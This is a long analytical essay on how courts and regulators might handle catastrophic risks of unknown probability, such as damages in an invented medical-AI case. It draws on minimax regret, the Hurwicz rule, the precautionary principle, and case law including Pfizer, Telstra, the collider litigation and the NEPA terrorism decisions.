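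Arrow and Hurwicz's consistency condition rules this out. *Decision-Making under Ignorance* explains that the condition implies a single ranking of the options, whichever of them are available. Under the Hurwicz rule, each option's score depends only on its own results, so at α = 0.5, B beats A whether or not C is available.

Defenders of minimax regret can reply that every rule for choosing under ignorance has some defect of this kind. Schwarz reports a proof by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson that no rule can satisfy five plausible conditions at once. One is that adding an option should not change how a person ranks two others. Another is that a person should prefer an option that is better in some state and worse in none, which the Hurwicz rule does not guarantee. Heal and Millner (2017), in *Uncertainty and Ambiguity in Environmental Economics*, argue that people should judge axioms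 by what they imply in combination, because an axiom that looks compelling alone may lead to unacceptable conclusions. They make this argument against Savage's axioms, but it would also allow a defender of minimax regret to give up the condition about added options, if the rule otherwise gave sensible results.

If a court minimises the largest regret, adding a proposal can change which of the existing proposals it should choose. The parties decide which proposals a court sees, so either might exploit this to move an award by billions with a proposal that it doesn't expect to win. Suppose the judge allows the jury to choose only among figures that an expert has proposed, and treats errors in either direction as equally bad. The experts propose $2 billion and $7 billion. The largest regret is $5 billion for each, so the jury has no reason to prefer either. If the plaintiff calls another expert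 who proposes $10 billion, the largest regret from awarding $2 billion rises to $8 billion, and the jury should choose $7 billion. If the defendant instead calls an expert who proposes $1 million, the largest regret from awarding $7 billion rises to almost $7 billion, and the jury should choose $2 billion.

The court can prevent this by measuring regret against every possible sum, as the derivation above does. The exact N is then among the options, so adding another figure doesn't change the best award in any state. The problem would return if a party proposed a different kind of remedy, such as an order to withdraw the system, that might do better than any award. The parties could still argue for a different upper limit, but that would affect the Hurwicz award just as much.

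### Adaptive diversification and staged awards

The economist Charles Manski uses minimax regret to argue that agencies should sometimes approve only some of a group of identical applications. Suppose 100 companies want to release the same kind of product. Each release will bring a net benefit of $30 million if the product is safe and a net loss of $10 million if it isn't. Approving all of them risks a regret of $1 billion, and refusing all of them risks $3 billion. If the agency approves 75, its regret is $750 million whether or not the product is safe, which is the smallest maximum regret it can achieve. Under maximin, it would refuse them all.

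Manski would have the agency pick the successful applicants at random. As Weisbach explains, the agency can then compare the groups as if it had run an experiment, and change its approval rate as it learns. Manski calls this adaptive diversification. The problem becomes harder when companies base their decision to apply on the approval rate, but he shows the strategy can still be desirable under some additional assumptions.

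A court deciding a single case has only one defendant, so it cannot spread its risk in this way. A legal system with many such cases could set different awards for similar developers and observe which ones invested in safety or withdrew their products. This would help it estimate u and o, but would reveal much less about the probability of catastrophe, which might remain unknown even after hundreds of safe releases. Courts also have a strong duty to treat like cases alike, and a developer would have good reason to complain if a lottery made it pay billions of dollars more than a similar developer.

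Staging the award would be easier to defend. In the invented case, the court could set a provisional award of $5.0 billion, collect $100 million immediately, and require the developer to post security for the rest. It would revise the total after five years of further testing. If the tests reduced the highest credible probability to 1 in 100,000, the range would be $1 million to $100 million. With equal weights on the two ends of the range, the award would fall to $50.5 million, and the developer would get $49.5 million back. If the tests instead raised the lowest probability to 1 in 10,000, the award would rise to $5.5 billion.

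This would give the developer a reason to pay for research, but also a reason to produce reassuring results, so someone else would have to run the tests. It also conflicts with Weil's rule that N should reflect what a reasonable person would have estimated before releasing the system. Under that rule, the court could use later tests only as evidence of what the developer could have discovered at the time. Both sides would also wait years for a final judgment.

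### Who should choose α

In *Rationally Arbitrary Decisions in Administrative Law* (2017), the Harvard law professor Adrian Vermeule finds "an inescapable element of arbitrariness" in any choice of α, the relative weight given to the best and worst cases. He argues that under genuine uncertainty, considering only the best case is as rational as considering only the worst, or using any weight in between. Proverbs support both pessimism ("better safe than sorry") and optimism ("nothing ventured, nothing gained"). Economists have derived pessimistic rules from axioms, but he points out that those axioms include an aversion to uncertainty, which a rational person need not have. He would let legislators and presidents set α and, where they have not, have judges defer to agencies.

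Vermeule is writing about agencies that must decide and have legal authority to choose. His argument applies poorly to a jury, which takes money from a defendant and works under constitutional limits meant partly to prevent arbitrary awards. Telling a developer that any α is rational would not adequately explain why it owed $5 billion rather than $101 million.

Farber replies that officials can constrain the choice of α. The Office of Management and Budget could publish benchmark values and review any agency that departed from them. Experiments on how people handle ambiguity might narrow the range, and officials could develop norms through experience. For awards, a legislature or an appeals court could set the benchmark. This would make α consistent between cases, but the value could still be wrong.

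The formula α = u / (u + o) supports a stronger reply, because courts already weigh the two kinds of error when they choose a standard of proof. The usual civil standard, more likely than not, treats mistakes against the defendant and against the plaintiff as equally bad, which gives an α of 0.5 and an award of $5.0 billion. Many American states require clear and convincing evidence before a jury may award punitive damages. If that means a probability of 75%, a wrongful award is three times as bad as a wrongful refusal, which gives an α of 0.25 and an award of $2.5 billion. The analogy is loose, since a standard of proof governs whether the defendant owes anything and α governs how much, but it ties α to a judgment already made in law for other reasons.

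For weighting the best and worst cases to work, α must reflect only the harm that errors would cause. Farber quotes the economist Nicholas Stern, whose 2007 review of climate change for the British government combined best and worst estimates in a similar way. Stern allowed the weight to reflect the decision-maker's pessimism, the size of the threat, and "possibly any hunch" about which probabilities were more plausible. If a juror adjusts α to fit a hunch about the system's danger, she is estimating the probability after all, and the defendant cannot cross-examine her about that estimate.

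## The case for precaution without a probability

A judge who uses the Hurwicz rule needs a range of probabilities and a weight α before she can set damages. Supporters of the precautionary principle start with the easier question of whether officials may act against a serious danger before anyone can show how likely it is. They say officials may, and some say they must. Courts in several countries have had to turn this answer into a legal test, so there is a record of how it works in practice. A court can use the test to decide when to act, but not to calculate damages.

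### Weak and strong versions

The best-known weak version is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under it, governments facing threats of serious or irreversible damage may not cite "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against environmental harm. The principle doesn't require any particular measure, and a government can still decline to act because a measure costs too much.

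Australia's federal environment statute has a similar provision, which the Federal Court of Australia has quoted. The Australian wording does not require measures to be cost-effective. The minister must take account of the precautionary principle when deciding whether to approve a project, but may still approve it.

Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, traces stronger versions of the precautionary principle to the United Nations World Charter for Nature of 1982, under which activities should not proceed when people do not fully understand their potential adverse effects. He also cites the Wingspread Declaration, which a meeting of environmentalists issued in 1998. It calls for precautions against any threat of harm to health or the environment, even a minor or reversible one, and puts the burden of proof on the proponent of the activity instead of the public.

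The burden of proof can decide a case by itself when the probability is unknown. Suppose society will tolerate a chance of up to 1 in 100,000 of the catastrophe in the invented case. The experts' range runs from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1,000, so nobody can prove whether the risk is above or below the limit. The developer may therefore continue if the public has to prove danger, but must stop if it has to prove safety itself. A rule about the burden has much the same effect as setting α at 0 or 1, because the court decides as if the probability were at one end of the range.

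### The objection that every option is forbidden

Sunstein accepts the weak version of the precautionary principle, which he thinks no reasonable person could reject. He objects to the strong version, which he reads as a presumption in favour of strict regulation whenever a risk is scientifically plausible. He argues that, applied consistently, it rules out every course of action, including doing nothing, because precautions carry risks too.

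One of Sunstein's examples is the American limit on arsenic in drinking water. In the worst case, leaving the limit at 50 parts per billion might cause more than 100 deaths a year. Lowering it to 10 parts per billion would cost more than $200 million a year and might save as few as six lives. EPA officials feared that the expense would drive some households to private wells, which often contain more arsenic. The spending might also harm people's health by making them poorer, because poorer people tend to be less healthy. Estimates of how much regulatory spending leads to one death run from $7 million to $50 million. At the lowest estimate, $200 million could lead to almost 30 deaths. Sunstein doesn't endorse any of the estimates, and economists dispute the mechanism, but under a strong precautionary principle a plausible risk is enough to count against the stricter limit.

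The objection doesn't depend on those estimates. Requiring long trials before a drug is approved protects patients from dangerous medicines but delays their access to useful ones. A country that bans nuclear power will probably burn more coal. In the hypothetical case, an order to withdraw a medical AI system would prevent a possible catastrophe, but patients the system would have saved would die.

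Even if the strong principle gives no guidance, many people find it helpful. Sunstein's explanation is psychological. People feel losses more keenly than forgone gains, and many assume that nature is benign and new technology is not. They also notice dangers that come easily to mind, and they pay little attention to probability when the outcome is frightening. As a result, they take precautions against the risks they notice and overlook the risks that those precautions create. This explanation is plausible, but it does not show that any particular precaution was mistaken.

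Sunstein considers several replies. One is that officials may habitually neglect slow or invisible dangers, so a bias towards precaution corrects an existing bias the other way. He accepts that this is sometimes true, but points out that officials may just as easily neglect the people who would benefit from a new technology. Another reply is that precaution protects the poor, who would suffer most from climate change. He answers that precaution can also harm the poor, who would gain most from cheaper and healthier genetically modified food.

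The philosopher Daniel Steel gives a more direct answer in his 2014 book on the precautionary principle. He treats the principle as a template with three blanks: how bad the harm must be, how good the evidence for it must be, and what precaution should follow. Anyone who fills in the blanks must then test the precaution against the same standards of harm and evidence, and adjust those standards if they would rule it out too. Steel calls this requirement consistency, and a version of the principle that meets it cannot forbid every option.

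In the invented case, a court might count only harms above $1 trillion, the threshold that Weil's paper set for uninsurable harm. The possible catastrophe would qualify, but the loss of 2,000 lives, valued at $20 billion using the regulators' figure, would not, so the principle would permit the court to order the developer to withdraw the system. This avoids paralysis only because the court excludes the 2,000 deaths when deciding whether the principle applies. It still has to count them when deciding how strict the precaution should be. The developer could also reply that its system might prevent a pandemic costing more than $1 trillion. The court would then have to compare the evidence for the two claims, and if it was equally good for both, the paralysis would return.

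### Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

In his 2006 article *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein later proposed two narrower principles of his own, an Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle and a Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle. Each limits precaution to a type of harm, as Gardiner did when he defended the precautionary principle on Rawls's conditions.

The first argument rests on the economic concept of option value. When people expect to learn more about a danger and one of their choices cannot be undone, it can be worth giving up some benefit now to keep the other choice open. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that this holds even for someone who is indifferent to risk. Their example was a natural area that developers could build on now or later. If the developers build and then learn that the area was precious, they cannot restore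 it, whereas waiting lets them build later if it turns out to be worth little.

Suppose a company is deciding whether to publish an AI model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy of it. Once the weights are public, the company cannot recall them. Publishing now does $6 billion of good if the model is safe and $10 billion of harm if it is dangerous. A year of testing would reveal which it is, but the delay would reduce the benefit of publishing a safe model to $5.5 billion.

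| Choice | If the model is safe | If the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Publish now | +$6 billion | −$10 billion |
| Test for a year, then decide | +$5.5 billion | $0 |

If the probability of danger is p, publishing now is worth $(6 − 16p) billion and waiting is worth $(5.5 − 5.5p) billion. Waiting is better whenever p is above 1 in 21. If p is 1 in 5, for example, publishing now is worth $2.8 billion and waiting is worth $4.4 billion. The $1.6 billion difference is the company's gain from keeping its choice open, after subtracting the cost of the delay.

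The company does not need to know the exact probability for this calculation, only whether it is above or below 1 in 21. That threshold depends on the quality of the tests. If they would catch only half of dangerous models, waiting is worthwhile only when the probability is above 1 in 11, and if they would reveal nothing, waiting only causes losses. Option value therefore supports a delay that produces information, but not an indefinite ban under which nobody learns anything.

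Sunstein recognises that irreversibility can count against precaution. A country that spends heavily on equipment to cut emissions cannot get the money back if warming turns out to be mild. Every death is irreversible, and in a trivial sense so is any loss of time, so the principle must also require that the harm be large. A delay can also be hard for an AI developer to reverse if a competitor takes its market while it waits.

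Under Sunstein's Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, regulators should take special measures against a catastrophic worst case even if they cannot judge its probability reliably. The principle doesn't depend on their learning more. Sunstein sets out increasingly demanding versions of it. At a minimum, officials should pay attention to the expected harm from unlikely disasters, which people tend to ignore. They should also count a disaster's wider effects on society, since a million deaths in one week would do more damage than a million over a century. He would also let them pay extra for safety, as people do when they buy insurance. The most demanding version, for cases in which nobody can assign probabilities at all, resembles maximin.

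At every stage, Sunstein wants regulators to consider what the precaution would cost and what new dangers it would create. This makes his principle much more defensible than the strong version he attacked in 2002, and much closer to cost-benefit analysis. But unlike Farber's α version, it has no formula for weighing these factors, so two regulators could both follow it and spend very different amounts on the same danger.

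### How European judges set a threshold

European Union judges set a threshold for applying the precautionary principle in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council*, a 2002 judgment of the Court of First Instance (now the General Court). For years, farmers had added small doses of antibiotics to animal feed to make livestock grow faster. Many scientists feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass that resistance to people, leaving doctors unable to rely on related drugs. Nobody had proved this link when the Council, which represents the member states' governments, banned four of the antibiotics in December 1998 and left four others on the market. Pfizer, the only producer of virginiamycin, one of the banned drugs, asked the Court to annul the ban.

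The Council had acted against scientific advice. According to the Court's press release, reproduced in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), the responsible scientific committee found insufficient evidence of a risk from virginiamycin and did not recommend withdrawing it. Pfizer argued that the Council was pursuing an unrealistic goal of "zero risk" for political reasons.

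The Court agreed with Pfizer about zero risk but upheld the ban. It held that officials may act before the reality and seriousness of a danger become fully apparent, but not on a purely hypothetical risk, meaning one founded on "mere conjecture". Before acting, they must obtain as thorough a scientific assessment as the urgency allows. The officials, who are politically responsible, then decide how much risk is acceptable. If they reject their scientific advisers' conclusion, they must examine the evidence carefully and impartially, including the advisers' reasoning.

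The judgment isn't quite a rule for acting without a probability, because the Court wanted officials to find out what they could about the likelihood of harm, though it did not insist on a number. *Precautionary principle: new developments in the case law* quotes the Court's statement that the purpose of a risk assessment is "to assess the degree of probability" of harm and its seriousness. The Court accepted that a full assessment might be impossible and that officials could act without one.

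The Court also required the ban to be proportionate. Under European law, this means that officials must choose the least burdensome measure that will work, and that the measure's disadvantages must not be out of proportion to its aim. The Court described cost-benefit analysis as one expression of this requirement, though it gave public health priority over economic interests. It noted that the Council had promised to re-examine the ban, so Pfizer might regain its market if the scientific evidence changed. Option-value reasoning also favours provisional measures of this kind.

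In a parallel case, the company Alpharma challenged the ban on another antibiotic, bacitracin zinc. The scientific committee had given no opinion on that drug before the ban. The Court upheld the ban because officials had enough evidence about other antibiotics of the same class. A regulator who applied this reasoning to AI could restrict a class of similar systems after a near-miss involving one of them, without waiting for each one to be tested.

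### A telephone mast in Cheltenham

An Australian judge set out a more structured test four years later, in *Telstra v Hornsby Shire Council* (2006). Telstra, a telephone company, wanted to build a mobile phone base station in Cheltenham, a Sydney suburb with poor coverage. Some residents feared that the station's electromagnetic emissions would make them ill, and the local council refused permission. Telstra appealed to the Land and Environment Court of New South Wales, where Chief Judge Brian Preston decided the matter afresh.

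Preston held that the principle applies only when there is a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage and scientific uncertainty about that threat. Bateman and Cashmere (2006) emphasise in *Getting connected with the precautionary principle* that objective scientific evidence must support the threat. If both conditions hold, the burden of proof shifts to the developer, and the decision-maker assumes that the threat is real unless the developer shows that it is absent or negligible. The precautions must still be proportionate. Preston said they should be stricter when the threat is more serious and more uncertain, but that a decision-maker must balance them against their costs and should not try to eliminate all risk.

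This rule combines the weak and strong versions of the precautionary principle. The developer has to answer a threat only after the public has established that it is credible, so a frightening story is not enough to stop a project.

The residents did not meet the first condition. According to InforMEA, a United Nations database of environmental law, the court found that the emissions complied with the public health standard and that no probative evidence supported the fear of harm. It granted permission with conditions. Preston's remarks on the shifting burden and proportionality therefore did not decide the case, although they explain how he thought the principle should work.

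The invented case would probably pass both courts' thresholds. The system has already injured someone in a way that revealed a larger danger, and experts for both sides agree that the probability was at least 1 in 10 million, a low figure but one based on evidence. Under Preston's test, the burden would then shift to the developer, which could not show that the risk was negligible unless the court regarded 1 in 1,000 as negligible. The European judges might reach the same result on different grounds, since they mostly asked whether officials had acted within their discretion. An American court hearing a tort claim would have no such official to defer to.

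### Suing to prevent the end of the world

Courts have come closest to judging an unquantifiable risk to everyone in the litigation over the Large Hadron Collider. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, built the collider under the French-Swiss border to smash protons together at very high energies. A few critics feared that the collisions might create microscopic black holes that would grow and swallow the Earth, or strangelets, a form of matter that would convert everything it touched into more of itself.

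CERN's main reply was that cosmic rays have struck the Earth, the Moon and the stars at higher energies than the collider's for billions of years without destroying them. Critics answered that particles made by cosmic rays would pass through the Earth at great speed, while some made in the collider might be slow enough to stay. In 2008, physicists responded with calculations about white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are so dense that they would have trapped even the fast particles.

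In March 2008, Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued in federal court in Hawaii to stop American participation in the Large Hadron Collider until someone had carried out a proper safety review. They argued that the government should have prepared an impact statement under the National Environmental Policy Act. The United States had contributed $531 million to the collider. Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case in September 2008. She held that this contribution did not make the collider a major federal action under the Act, because the United States paid only a small share of the cost and did not control the machine. She acknowledged that scientists disagreed but did not decide who was right.

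The Ninth Circuit affirmed in 2010 for a different reason. It held that Wagner had no standing to sue because he had shown only a speculative fear, not a credible threat of harm. An American court also could not have removed the danger, because CERN would have run the collider whatever the American government did. The judges mentioned that the alleged injury was the destruction of the Earth, but the size of the injury did not affect their analysis.

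Germany's Federal Constitutional Court examined the substance more closely when it rejected a complaint about CERN's experiments in February 2010. A German citizen argued that the state's duty to protect life obliged Germany, a CERN member, to oppose the experiments. The court required her to explain coherently how the disaster could happen. A general distrust of physics was not enough, and the size of the feared harm did not excuse her from this requirement. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, opponents could stop any research by imagining a sufficiently terrible result.

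That reasoning deals well with invented dangers, but it is hard on a critic who has a real point and cannot prove it, particularly where most of the experts work for the project. Eric Johnson, an American law professor, addressed this problem in *The Black Hole Case*, a 2009 article in the *Tennessee Law Review*. He thought the ordinary test for an injunction fails in such a case. A judge normally compares the harm of wrongly refusing the order with the harm of wrongly granting it, weighted by how likely each side is to be right. If the harm is the end of the world, almost any probability above zero would justify an order. But the judge cannot work out the probability herself, and nearly everyone qualified to advise her has an interest in seeing the collider run.

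Johnson proposed that the judge examine how far she can trust the assurance of safety, instead of trying to resolve the physics. She would ask whether the underlying theory is settled or still changing, and whether the scientists did the safety work carefully. She would also look for signs that wishful thinking, money, careers or loyalty to the institution had influenced their conclusions. Judges are competent to ask these questions because they assess the reliability of witnesses and organisations every day. CERN was open to criticism on these grounds because its safety arguments had changed. Physicists first thought the collider could not make black holes. When new theories suggested that it might, they relied on the prediction that small black holes evaporate, and later added the argument from dense stars.

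A weakness of the proposal is that evidence of bias gives a judge reason to doubt an assurance of safety but does not show that the danger is real. A scientist who stands to gain from an experiment may still be right that it is safe, and a theory that changes in response to criticism may be improving. Johnson's questions can therefore help a judge decide how much independent review to demand, but they are a poor basis for estimating the probability of harm.

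They would suit an AI case at least as well. A judge could ask whether the developer changed its reasons for thinking the system safe each time a test went badly, who paid the evaluators, and what happened to employees who raised concerns. The invented case also avoids the obstacles that defeated the collider suits, because the plaintiff has a real injury that gives her standing and the developer controls the system. But the developer has no equivalent of the cosmic-ray argument. Advanced AI systems have not occurred in nature for billions of years, so the developer cannot cite a long record of survival to show that the probability of catastrophe is tiny.

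### Precaution and frontier AI

The *International AI Safety Report*, which a panel of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published in January 2025, said that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, their measures may prove unnecessary or ineffective. If they wait for strong evidence, a danger may arrive before they are ready. The second edition, of February 2026, kept the term but did not say whether governments should rather risk acting too early or too late.

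In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argued against demanding strong evidence of harm before regulating, because developers hold much of the information and the demand gives them less reason to look for problems or disclose what they find. They compare it to the calls for more research that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used to delay regulation. They recommend rules that would produce evidence, such as requirements to document systems and report incidents. These rules are cheap and reversible, so they easily satisfy the Rio version, and they supply the information that makes waiting worthwhile.

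In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, released a statement that takes a strong form of precaution. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that would outperform people at essentially all cognitive tasks, until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be built safely and controllably, and strong public support. As under the World Charter for Nature, uncertainty about the possible harm is enough to block the activity. Sunstein's objection applies here, since a long ban would also delay any cures such systems might find. The statement doesn't specify how good the evidence of safety must be.

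California took a weaker approach in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of September 2025. The Act defines catastrophic risks by size, as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Large developers must publish how they assess and limit these risks, and report critical safety incidents to the state. The risk must be foreseeable and material, but the legislature set no minimum probability. The maximum civil penalty is $1 million per violation, regardless of any estimate of the catastrophe's probability or size.

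### What a court could order instead of an award

The jury in the invented case couldn't use the precautionary principle to choose between $1 million and $10 billion, because all versions of the principle concern whether to take precautions and how strict they should be. A court or legislature that relied on the principle would therefore do better to choose a remedy that doesn't depend on N, the expected uninsurable harm.

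The most obvious option is an injunction ordering the developer to withdraw the system until independent evaluators have tested it. This would delay the system's use but provide information about the risk. American law makes such an injunction difficult to get. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a case about the effect of Navy sonar on whales, the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff seeking a preliminary injunction must show that irreparable injury is likely, not merely possible. A catastrophe with a probability of at most 1 in 1,000 is not likely in any ordinary sense. A plaintiff might succeed by citing smaller injuries that the system would probably repeat, but the injunction would then rest on those injuries, and the risk of catastrophe would add little to the case. A legislature could lower the standard for catastrophic risks.

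Compulsory insurance is less drastic, and Weil already favours it. The law could require every developer to buy as much cover as insurers will sell, perhaps the $10 billion he mentions. American nuclear law works roughly like this. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, operators of large reactors must buy the maximum private insurance available and contribute to a shared fund if an accident exceeds it. Together, the insurance and the fund provide about $16 billion. Legislators could set such a requirement by finding out how much cover insurers can provide, without estimating the probability of a meltdown. Insurers still have to estimate that probability to set a premium. They risk their own money on the estimate, as Knight's manufacturer did, but they have no reason to charge for harm beyond the policy's limit.

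*Ecologic*, Kysar's paper on nanotechnology, recommends environmental assurance bonds as a compromise between cost-benefit analysis and strict precaution. Under such a bond, a company may go ahead with a risky activity if it first puts money at risk and accepts financial responsibility for the worst outcome the activity threatens. Critics object to setting the bonds at the worst case. Kysar defends doing so because he thinks that for many new technologies nobody can identify the optimal incentive, even in principle, and that the bond gives companies a reason to find out how dangerous their products are.

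The worst outcome in the invented case is $10 trillion in harm, and no company could post a bond that large. The court or regulator would have to accept less, and the principle does not determine how much less. If the developer had to borrow at 5% to post a $10 billion bond, equal to the highest expected harm in the range, it would pay about $500 million a year in interest. It would get the $10 billion back if later evidence showed the system to be safe, whereas it could not recover punitive damages. But the bond cannot compensate anyone for a catastrophe that destroys the courts, so its value lies in how it changes what the developer does beforehand.

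The simplest remedy is a fixed statutory sum. A legislature could require any developer whose system causes a specified kind of near-miss to pay, say, $500 million in addition to compensation. Neither side would need to call an expert on the probability of catastrophe. The award might also be easier to defend constitutionally, because courts have generally reviewed statutory damages under a more lenient test from 1919, which asks whether the sum is wholly disproportionate to the offence. The legislature would still have to define the near-miss, and a jury would have to decide whether one had occurred.

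A fixed sum also implies a probability, even if nobody states it. For a catastrophe costing $10 trillion, $500 million is the expected harm at a probability of 1 in 20,000. Every developer would pay that sum, whether the true probability for its system was 1 in 10 million or 1 in 1,000. The legislature could defend the amount as a political judgment about how much precaution to require, which voters can change, unlike a jury's verdict.

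## The case for refusing to assign a number

A fixed statutory penalty still implies an estimate, and a court that wanted to avoid making one could leave the catastrophe out of the damages. Lawyers call this "refusal to quantify", but they also use the phrase for two quite different decisions. In one, a court requires officials to study or act on a danger without putting a number on it. In the other, a court accepts whatever an agency decided, because the agency had to decide and the evidence favoured no option over another.

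In the invented case, a court that valued the unquantified risk at zero would add nothing to the award for the catastrophe. A court that acted on the risk without assigning it a number might impose a heavier penalty within the ordinary limits. One that deferred to the jury would uphold any sum between $1 million and $10 billion.

### The rule against speculative damages

A plaintiff in an American court must prove her losses with reasonable certainty. If a fire destroys a shop a week before it opens, the owner can recover the value of the building and the stock. But the court may reject a claim for ten years of lost profits as speculative, because the shop had no trading record from which a jury could estimate them.

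The rule does not require an exact figure. In *Story Parchment Co. v. Paterson Parchment Paper Co.* (1931), a manufacturer proved that its competitors had conspired to ruin it but could not prove exactly how much it had lost. The Supreme Court let the jury estimate the loss. It held that a claim fails if nobody can tell whether the wrong did any damage, but not if only the amount is uncertain. In *Bigelow v. RKO Radio Pictures* (1946), the Court added that a wrongdoer should bear the risk of the uncertainty its own wrong created. The jury still needs relevant data and may not guess.

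Plaintiffs have more difficulty when the harm they fear has not happened. In *Ayers v. Township of Jackson* (1987), chemicals from a New Jersey landfill had polluted the wells of several hundred residents. Their expert testified that the exposure had increased their risk of disease but could not say by how much. The state's Supreme Court refused to award anything for this unquantified risk. It did allow damages for regular medical checks, whose cost the jury could work out from the evidence.

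Courts sometimes award damages for a probability when they have statistics. In *Herskovits v. Group Health Cooperative* (1983), a delay in diagnosing lung cancer had reduced a patient's chance of surviving five years from 39% to 25%. The Washington Supreme Court allowed a claim for the lost chance, although he would probably have died anyway. Unlike the New Jersey residents, who had not yet fallen ill, this patient had died. Still, the decision shows that the court had no general objection to probabilities.

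The developer in the invented case would rely on *Ayers*, since the catastrophe never happened and nobody can say how likely it was. The plaintiff would rely on *Story Parchment*. She would argue that the wrong was exposing the public to a danger, and that every expert agrees the danger existed, so only its size is uncertain. She could add that the rule against speculative damages concerns compensation, whereas Weil's award is punitive. These are good answers, but under *Bigelow* even a jury that resolves doubts against the wrongdoer needs data from which to estimate an amount, and the experts have no data favouring one part of the range over another.

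### Terrorism at a nuclear plant

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission once cited the lack of a probability as a reason not to study a danger, a decision that led to the Ninth Circuit case *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006). In December 2001, three months after the September 11 attacks, a California utility applied to store spent fuel at its Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. A local group and the Sierra Club wanted the environmental review to consider a terrorist attack.

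The Commission refused to analyze a possible attack. It argued that an attack was too remote a consequence of licensing the site, and that nobody could determine the risk, so an analysis would probably be meaningless. It added that the National Environmental Policy Act did not require worst-case analysis, and that a public review was the wrong place to discuss security.

The court held that none of these grounds justified a blanket refusal. Even if the probability of an attack was "unquantifiable," analysts could still work out how terrorists might carry it out, which weapons they might use, where the site was vulnerable and how much radiation might escape. The Commission was already conducting a "top to bottom" review of nuclear security, and in 1983 it had recommended using expert judgment, numerical or qualitative, when data about the causes of accidents were scarce. The judges found this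 work hard to reconcile with the claim that an attack was too speculative to discuss.

The court accepted that the Act no longer required worst-case analysis, as the Supreme Court had held in *Methow Valley*. But the groups had asked for a study of terrorist attacks, which need not assume the worst attack imaginable. The Commission still had to do the analysis, even if secrecy limited what it could publish.

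Farber cites the Commission's policy on terrorism as an example of what goes wrong when officials consider only the dangers they can quantify. He calls a policy of ignoring all the others "literally a recipe for disaster". The Commission was improving security at nuclear sites at the time, so it had not ignored the danger altogether, but it refused to discuss attacks in its environmental reviews, where the public could have seen the danger weighed against the project.

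The utility asked the Supreme Court to review the decision. The Department of Justice's brief in the case, *Pacific Gas Elec Co v San Luis Obispo Mothers Peace*, lists as one of the questions whether the Commission must consider an attack even if it cannot quantify the risk well enough to help it decide. The Court declined to hear the case, and the Third Circuit then disagreed with the Ninth. Legal Planet's *NEPA and terrorism* (2009) reports that New Jersey wanted the Commission to study an air attack before renewing the Oyster Creek plant's licence for twenty years, and that the court found the Commission did not have to.

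The Ninth Circuit's rule turned out to be fairly easy to satisfy. The Commission studied possible attacks at Diablo Canyon and concluded that they would not have significant environmental effects. The group sued again, and the Ninth Circuit ruled against it in *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2011). In *San Diego Navy Broadway Complex Coalition v. USDOD*, the court again required an agency to consider terrorism, this time at a Navy site in downtown San Diego, but found that the Navy had done enough. An agency that refused to consider terrorism today might fare better, because in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) the Supreme Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies about what an environmental review must cover.

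Unlike an agency writing an impact statement, a jury has to name a sum. But it can still use the kind of evidence the Ninth Circuit wanted, such as how the AI system might have caused a catastrophe, which safeguards failed and what the developer knew. This evidence would help the jury judge how badly the developer behaved, and in *Philip Morris v. Williams* the Supreme Court allowed juries to consider the risk to other people for that purpose. The jury could therefore increase ordinary punitive damages because of the danger, without multiplying the possible harm by a probability.

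### Zero is also a number

Leaving a benefit out of a sum gives the same total as valuing it at zero, even if officials say they have declined to value it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) did this in 2006, when it set fuel-economy standards for light trucks, such as pickups and sport utility vehicles. It tightened the standards until the cost of a further improvement would equal the benefit. The benefits included the fuel that drivers would save but not the reduction in carbon dioxide, whose value NHTSA considered too uncertain because published estimates varied so widely.

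In the Ninth Circuit's *Center for Biological Diversity v. NHTSA* (2008), the agency's lawyers argued that it had assigned no value to reducing carbon emissions, which they said was different from valuing the reductions at zero. The judges saw no difference. They noted that counsel had admitted that the range of estimates began at $3 per ton of carbon. The evidence was consistent with many values, but it did not support zero, which NHTSA had in effect used.

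The court had stronger evidence than a jury in an AI case would have. Peer-reviewed studies had estimated the harm from carbon emissions, and several commenters had recommended the same figure as a National Academy of Sciences committee, $50 per ton of carbon, or about 15 cents per gallon of petrol saved. One group cited values of up to $26.50 per ton of carbon dioxide. That is about $97 per ton of carbon, roughly thirty times the $3 minimum. In the invented case, the highest probability is ten thousand times the lowest, and no group of experts has settled on a figure in between.

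The judges also accepted that an agency may sometimes decline to supply a number. They distinguished an earlier case, *Citizens for Clean Air v. EPA* (1992), in which the Environmental Protection Agency had declined to consider recycling as a way to reduce pollution from a waste incinerator. The challengers in that case had no hard evidence that recycling would help when the incinerator already had modern pollution controls. *Center for Biological Diversity* therefore requires an agency to supply a number only if the evidence supports one.

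By the same reasoning, a court in the invented case should not set the catastrophe component at zero. The lowest probability the experts accept gives an expected harm of $1 million, so zero is outside the range, and no α in the Hurwicz rule would produce it. But this argument alone supports only the first $1 million. The Ninth Circuit also did not have to choose among the carbon estimates. It sent the standards back to NHTSA, and in 2010 a group of federal agencies settled on a central value of $21 per ton of carbon dioxide. A judge who rejects a jury's figure can usually only order a new trial or offer the plaintiff a smaller sum.

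### How often agencies leave out the number

American agencies regularly issue major rules without full figures for their costs and benefits. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Managing Uncertainty in Benefit-Cost Analysis* reports that the White House Office of Management and Budget reviewed 30 major rules in fiscal year 2023, not counting those that mainly transfer money. Eleven of them (36.7%) did not quantify either costs or benefits.

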